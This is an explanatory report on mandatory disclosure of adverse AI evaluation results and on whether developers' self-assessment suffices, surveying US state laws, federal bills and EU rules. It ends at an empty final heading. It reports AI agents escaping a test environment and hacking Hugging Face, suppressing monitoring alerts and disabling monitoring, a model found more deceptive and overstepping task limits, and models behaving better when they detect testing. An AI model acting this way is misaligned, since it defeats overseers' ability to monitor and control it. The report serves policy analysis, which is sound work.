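# Mandatory disclosure of adverse AI evaluation results, and whether developers' self-assessment suffices

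## What an adverse evaluation result is and how it reaches a report

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run most of these tests themselves. They also keep the records, judge the outcome, and choose what goes into the model report. This document, which companies often call a system card, accompanies a new model and summarises its evaluations. An adverse result undermines a claim that the developer makes about its model or relies on when deciding what to do with it. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should be legally required to disclose adverse results, and whether results recorded only by the developer should be trusted even where disclosure is required.

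OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026 included a hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model states falsehoods. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. The early copies gave 4.2%. By the time most readers could open the page that afternoon, it gave 2%, and by the next evening it gave 4.2% again. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. For some hours, Astra therefore appeared to err about a fifth as often as its predecessor, compared with about a third under the original numbers. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate, and that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. This may well be right, and two figures moving together look more like a change of settings than a doctored number.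 But nobody outside OpenAI could tell, because the benchmark is internal and both 2% and 4.2% are self-recorded results, meaning that the developer made and keeps the only record. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card omitted even the number of test items.

### What counts as adverse

A high score can be an adverse result when the test measures a dangerous capability. It undermines the claim that the model is too weak to do serious harm, though the same capability may help sell the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had tested Astra, then unreleased, and concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit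 severe risks. At the critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

Bad behaviour undermines a different claim, that the model does what people ask and reports honestly on what it did. OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than the earlier model and did not stay within the limits of its tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A safeguard can also fail regardless of the model's own tendencies. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was running internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and California's attorney general later cited that disclosure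 in a lawsuit.

Each kind of evaluation can falsely reassure for a different reason. A dangerous capability can look absent if testers don't try hard to elicit it, and a safeguard can look sound if the people attacking it lack skill or time. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe no one is watching.

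### From test to publication

Developers choose which tests to run, and that choice affects which adverse results they find. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The firm's test and OpenAI's evidently count different things, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer that runs only one test will have only one result. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests made of single prompts may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported. Developers also decide which versions to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explained that the company had not rerun its safety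 evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary version strong proxies. That reasoning is sensible, but if it was mistaken, OpenAI had no adverse result to disclose because it had not run the tests on that setting.

Engineers then set up the model by choosing a checkpoint (one saved state of the model), a level of reasoning effort, and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory). ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ran Astra in its standard harness and got 62.7%. With an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, the score was 99.9%. A company advertising a model's abilities has good reason to prefer the stronger harness. In a dangerous-capability test, it has reason to prefer a weaker one, which makes the model look safer than it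 would be with a good harness. Developers sometimes choose a setup more likely to produce an adverse result. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without the system-level safeguards it normally runs with, to see the model's underlying behaviour.

The team may run the test several times. Reuel and Hardy described to Forlini a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing", which is rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the best score. Each run can be honest, but if scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will overstate it by about three points on average. OpenAI tells readers that its published scores are the maximum at any effort level.

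The company also decides what to keep from each run. A log can hold everything the model did or only the final score, which doesn't show behaviour that nobody was looking for. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

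In large test sets, the grader that scores the answers is often another language model. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for disallowed content, its graders checked each answer against OpenAI's own policy, so anything the policy permits counted as a pass. For factual accuracy, the company compared its automated grader with human reviewers and found that they agreed 75% of the time. It inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans. That may be right, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of those disagreements.

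Developers have the most discretion when they interpret results. The same system card shows gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, doing worse than its predecessor in five categories of disallowed content. OpenAI attributed three of the drops to noise because they were not statistically significant. The other two were significant. For threatening hate speech, the company observed that another of its models performed similarly. For sexual exploitation, its researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke policy but were of low severity. To its credit, OpenAI published all of this and promised improvements, but a less forthcoming developer could have made the same judgements and left out the results. Statistical significance also depends on the size of the test, which is why the missing item count for Astra matters. A rise in failures from 5% to 8% could easily be chance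 if each model answered 200 items, but almost certainly would not be if each answered 2,000.

Developers must also judge whether a result crosses a threshold. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but treated the model as High anyway. It could have interpreted the same evidence as grounds for the lower classification.

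Findings about severe risks next go to internal review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from two reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. A reviewer who never sees the raw logs depends on whoever wrote those reports. A company acting in good faith can also leave out an adverse result at this stage if it fixes the fault, retests the model, and publishes only the second test.

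The final steps are summarizing the results and publishing them. At OpenAI, separate research teams calculate their own metrics and pass them to a central team, and detail can be lost in the handover. Some bad results are still published. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant shows its score on hateful content falling to 0.827 from its predecessor's 0.904, and on gore to 0.703 from 0.867, where higher is better. Outsiders often cannot check the good results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and that nobody else can reproduce them.

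### Four ways a result goes missing

Sometimes a developer never produces the adverse result. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to help it recognise users in distress, it created new evaluation sets and used them to compare the updated model with the August version. Those tests could not have warned anyone in August because they did not yet exist. Only an obligation to run them could have helped, since a disclosure duty (a legal obligation to reveal adverse results without being asked) applies only to results a developer already has.

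Nobody records other results, as with the agents that OpenAI failed to watch closely enough in July. The remedy would be a rule about logging and monitoring. Without one, a company under a disclosure duty might even benefit from keeping sparse records.

A company may also leave a result unpublished. xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but the results were not published, according to Fortune's *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*. In September 2026, Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, mostly in internal safety tests with unpublished results. None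 of these cases was known to have caused tangible harm, and many may be trivial. Projects that collect published scores cannot fill this gap because they cover only published results, a limit that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) acknowledges in its own database.

The California lawsuit, filed on November 16, 2026, relies partly on results of this sort. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. These were incidents during tests that nobody set out to measure, but they bear directly on OpenAI's assurance about controls and oversight. No court has ruled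 on the allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

Finally, a company or the press can report a result misleadingly. After Astra's launch, news coverage compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web acknowledged that it had published the faulty comparison itself. Every number in the comparison was accurate, so it is hard to write a law against this kind of omission. The rule would have to cover the test conditions as well as the score.

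### Who tests and who receives the results

The tests so far have mostly been in-house, run by the developer's own staff. In contracted evaluation, the developer invites an outside organisation to test the model on terms they both agree to. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before the model's release but got four. A voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work, so an outside evaluation, like an in-house one, can fail to produce a result.

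An independent evaluator chooses its own tests and publishes without asking permission. Few organisations are fully independent, because testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but has disclosed that this free use and its work with nonpublic models incentivize "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

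A result can also be disclosed to different audiences. Publication lets anyone examine it, including people who would misuse it, a tension that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the transparency-security trade-off. A regulator can receive details that would be unsafe to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates public system cards from the private periodic reports that some recent laws require. An evaluator may see more than the public or a regulator but be free to repeat little of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. It describes a possible contract clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review.

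### How the dispute took shape

Developers issued reports on their models, at first called "model cards", before any law required them to. In July 2023 several leading companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not join them. That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of major AI systems to give the Commerce Department their safety test results. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests* noted that the companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

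*Required Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, summarised public comments that already showed the main lines of disagreement. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, wanted government to let industry assess itself, and OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should suffice at least for matters such as testing before release. The research group GovAI recommended compulsory third-party audits before and after deployment. The NTIA favoured requiring independent evaluations "where warranted".

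Defenders of self-assessment argue that developers know their models best and can test them and judge the results without a special duty to publish the bad ones. Supporters of a disclosure duty would leave testing to the developer but legally require it to reveal results that undermine its claims. Those who want outside checking respond that this duty would cover only what the developer chose to test and record, so someone else must examine the model or the records. The three groups disagree about how reliable self-recorded results are, whether a duty to report bad results would make companies test less, and what a developer may withhold and from whom.

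## What the law makes developers disclose

No American law requires an AI developer to disclose every adverse evaluation result. Several laws require particular documents at particular times, and a developer must disclose a bad result only if it belongs in one of them. CNA, a Singaporean news channel, reported in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers, or falls under an industry-specific reporting rule. European Union law requires more disclosure, but most of the information goes to a regulator rather than the public.

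### California's SB 53

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, but only California's is in force so far. That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

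SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The disputed hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5's results on hateful content therefore fall outside the law.

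Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, and uses third parties. It must also comply with the framework, so a promise to run a certain test becomes a legal obligation. But the developer decides what to promise, because the law prescribes no tests or thresholds. It can also materially change the framework without approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

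The part of SB 53 closest to a disclosure duty is the transparency report. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. If a developer's test shows that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, and the company releases the model with safeguards, the result still belongs in the report.

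However, the developer often doesn't have to report the capability until it releases the model, which may be months after finding it. If it never releases the model, no report is due, so the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra did not trigger one. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. SB 53 also does not require a developer to update the report when a test goes badly after release, unless it then deploys a substantially modified version.

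The Act standardises little of what developers must report, although the California Legislature declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. A summary need not give the number of test items, the number of runs or the settings. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. No similar rule requires them to keep their test logs.

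A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The government may learn of a bad result about an unreleased model this way, but only if the company has assessed the risk of using that model internally.

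SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. The exception still leaves room for judgement, and a company could probably defend a safety claim based on proxy results, such as those OpenAI relied on for gpt-5-thinking-pro.

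Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause names only large developers, even though some duties, including incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, also apply to smaller ones.

A summer 2025 draft of California's bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the audits in September, shortly before passing the bill. A developer must still report how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any.

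Employees can sometimes disclose test results that the law does not require their employer to publish. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act. It does not list journalists among the protected recipients. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and an unpublished test result could be good evidence of such a danger.

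### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, summarised the frontier AI laws in July 2026 and found the act very similar to California's SB 53. The act requires a more detailed framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to most bad test results, because they are not incidents and belong in the model report, on the same timetable as in California.

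Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California dropped. It is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Every large developer must then hire an independent third-party auditor each year.

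The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on its findings. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, make no copies and keep them confidential. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make public both a summary and a version with any redactions, which must also go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

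This is a compliance audit. As METR explains, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. The audit could still expose a missing result, because the auditor must check that the developer published the required model reports, including summaries of its risk assessments. The obvious way to check is to compare the reports with the developer's own records, which could reveal a bad result that the developer recorded but left out. The audit would not catch a weak test that the developer ran exactly as its framework described.

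Illinois's amendment to its general whistleblower law also gives employees more options for reporting violations. The amendment does not specify who may receive a disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who takes evidence of a violation to the press.

### When a failed test counts as an incident

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines than model reports. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

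Almost every incident on SB 53's list involves harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count if they result in death or bodily injury, and so does harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The one exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Even this counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

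The exclusion sensibly keeps the office that receives incident reports from being flooded with cases of deception that testers deliberately provoked. But it depends on the purpose of the test, not on how serious the finding is. If a developer builds a test to learn whether its model will secretly disable monitoring, and the model does so in half the runs, the developer has no incident to report. The developer may have to report the same behavior within 15 days if it occurs during an ordinary coding test, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. A company that tests for deception thoroughly would therefore find most of its evidence in tests that the reporting rule doesn't cover.

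SB 53's list of reportable incidents does not include dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the incident rule did not require it to tell anyone.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), keeps the same exclusion in almost identical words about evaluations designed to elicit deception. Its definition of an incident is otherwise wider. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and the exclusion does not apply to them. An agent's escape from its test environment could therefore be reportable as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that phrase and a developer might dispute the classification. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. According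 to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsors' earlier draft had allowed 15 days.

A less prominent bill comes closer to requiring developers to disclose test results. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would have the Commerce Department designate the models covered and give their developers seven days to report certain dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the department, even if no harm had resulted. The behaviour includes attempts to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or resist shutdown. The capabilities include materially helping people attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

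This bill also excludes some behaviour seen in tests, but on much stricter terms. The exclusion applies only if the developer elicited the behaviour solely through an evaluation designed for that purpose, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. In the example of the model that disables monitoring in half the runs, the developer would have to argue that the result reveals nothing about real use, which would be hard to argue if it ran the test to learn about real use. The bill has no evaluation exclusion for dangerous capabilities.

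In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Governments could not use the report to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting rule or respond to a danger. Evidence obtained independently would remain usable. Fines for not reporting could reach $2 million a day.

### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act would add two kinds of outside review. "Large" developers, which the bill defines as those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge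 whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, which a compliance audit does not do.

A verification organisation would report at least every six months and send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before the government saw them. The organisation would have seven days to file a supplementary report if it later concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, or that something the developer had told the department had become inaccurate or materially misleading. An adverse result could therefore reach the government between releases, provided the organisation learned of it. The bill would give the organisation access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

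Under the bill, a developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or "convey a false impression", about the subjects its model report must cover. California's SB 53 is broader in that it doesn't require knowledge and its ban applies to statements anywhere. The bill is broader in covering false impressions, which would plainly include a report that was accurate line by line but misleading as a whole. It would also penalise very large developers for material omissions in their responses to a verification organisation's findings. Developers would have to send the department unredacted copies of any model report they redacted for the public. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists risk assessments among the contents of that report.

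None of this is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. As of December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than itself. Trahan's office had said that the original would federalise the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats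 will control both chambers.

H.R. 9477 has made even less progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one sponsor, Republican Nathaniel Moran, and no action since the House referred the bill to the same committee in June. In a press release posted on Capitol Releases, Moran argued that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong" with advanced AI.

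A related Senate bill, S. 5061, introduced in July, has a more general stated purpose. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a bill to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents and risks. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reported in September that their draft might let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test their products. A company would then have to produce evidence when asked, which is different from having to volunteer bad results. Semafor reported that month that the negotiators had not published their text.

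### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document that testing. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a failed test alone does not qualify. The rules generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

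Bad test results reach the AI Office mainly through the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a model report. In it, the signatory must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, document how it identified, analysed and mitigated them, and describe any involvement of independent evaluators.

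The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets officials see some of what the model did, while readers of a Californian summary have only the developer's description. But if a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random samples will include one of those runs only about 5% of the time.

A signatory must also update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. A bad test result after release can meet that condition, and the developer must then send the updated report to the AI Office. Of the rules now in force, this is the closest to a true disclosure duty. The public may never see the result, because signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Act's definition also excludes models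 used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which leaves a gap for models that never reach the market.

These obligations have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a request with incomplete or misleading information, which could include reporting only its good results.

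The AI Act relies more on developers' self-assessment for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers. Under Article 43, most providers of these systems may use a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms. No outside body has to confirm this, except for some biometric systems.

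If a pre-sale test goes badly, the provider must fix the system before selling it but does not have to tell anyone. After sale, Article 20 requires the provider to correct or withdraw a system that does not conform, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities immediately. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

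### Colorado's abandoned duty

Colorado passed a more direct disclosure duty in 2024, also for systems that make or influence important decisions about people. If a developer learned from its own testing that a system in use had caused unlawful discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every organisation it knew was using the system. The 90 days ran from the discovery, so the developer could not wait for its next product release. The notice would have reached the customers, who were in the best position to stop using the system.

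The duty never took effect. After sustained opposition from industry, legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that is mainly about telling people when automated systems help decide matters such as jobs or loans. As a result, nobody knows whether developers would have reported, or tested less to avoid having anything to report.

### Silence, half-truths and the case against OpenAI

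General American law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under a central part of the main securities-fraud rule over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The missing fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

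Consumer law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and CNA notes that this could cover a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But in 1984 the commission held that International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at their drivers, had not deceived customers by staying silent about the hazard. It did find the failure to warn unfair, a separate ground that requires proof of substantial injury to consumers. That is hard to show for a test result that has not yet led to harm.

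A developer might test a safeguard twice and find that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in one test and 60% in the other. If the company advertises the 99% and hides the 60%, it has probably told a half-truth, but if it publishes neither, it has probably done nothing wrong under these general rules. On their own, the rules therefore give a cautious company a reason to say less. They matter more when another law, such as SB 53, requires the company to publish a summary of results, because leaving out the 60% may then make the summary misleading.

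Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A break-in that exposed a model's weights might well qualify, but a poor score on a safety test would not, because it is not a cybersecurity incident.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far existing law reaches. In one part of the case, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly claimed constant oversight but admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If OpenAI had never described its oversight, the state would have needed another theory, such as that the safeguards themselves were inadequate.

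SB 53's incident rule would probably not have required disclosure of the figure of 80. The rule covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported that these episodes did. Some might still qualify as deceptive subversion of the company's controls, especially those in which agents suppressed monitoring alerts, but the state would have to show that they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's ban on misleading statements seems more likely to apply, since an assurance about oversight could count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI could respond that the assurance was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Whether that defense succeeded would depend heavily on what its staff knew then, and so on records that OpenAI itself made and kept.

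A win for California would give developers a strong reason to check their public assurances against their test results, but it would not by itself require them to publish those results. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which was late for anyone who needed the information to protect themselves.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do if its own test goes badly | Recipient | Deadline |
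|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Summarise results of catastrophic-risk assessments done under its framework | Public; state emergency office for risks from internal use | At release; every three months for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much as in California | Public | At release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much as in California, with a compliance audit | Public; auditor | At release; audit every year |
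| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committee | Report results of catastrophic-risk assessments; very large developers also face outside assessment | Public; Commerce Department | At release; outside assessment at least every six months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Bill in House committee | Report dangerous capabilities and some dangerous behaviour | Commerce Department | Seven days |
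| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, frontier models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Document the risk in the model report, and update the report if its justification fails | AI Office | Before release; after release, when the report needs updating |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Before sale, fix the system; after sale, also notify others | Distributors and users; authorities if there is a risk | Immediately, where there is a risk |
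| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Replaced before it took effect | Report likely discrimination by a system in use | Attorney general; known users of the system | 90 days |
| US consumer and securities law | In force | Avoid misleading statements; no general duty to report test results | None specified | None |

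## The case that developers' own assessment is enough

Most opponents of new duties for AI developers object to specific measures, such as government approval before release or compulsory audits. Some accept that the law should make developers publish something, and hardly anyone argues that developers should test their own models and answer to nobody. The opponents' arguments still make a serious case for leaving both the testing and the judgement to the developer.

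### What the companies pledged in September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

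Each company pledged four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they follow human intentions) during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended"
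- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them

The accord therefore goes only a little beyond pure self-assessment. The outside evaluator examines the company's controls, not whether its published results are right. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The evaluator's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers commits a company to publish an adverse result or send it to the government. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

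Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord created no new legal requirements, though the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Some of the signatories want much more than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was "a start". Two months later he asked Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Both companies have promised independent evaluators access similar to an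 employee's. It would be wrong to count either company as believing that self-assessment is enough.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are closer to that view. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that both have often urged Trump to keep regulation light, and that they and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Even so, Zuckerberg welcomed the accord's "multiple layers of audits and reviews". Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has suggested that AI companies review one another's models, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

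### Critics of mandates

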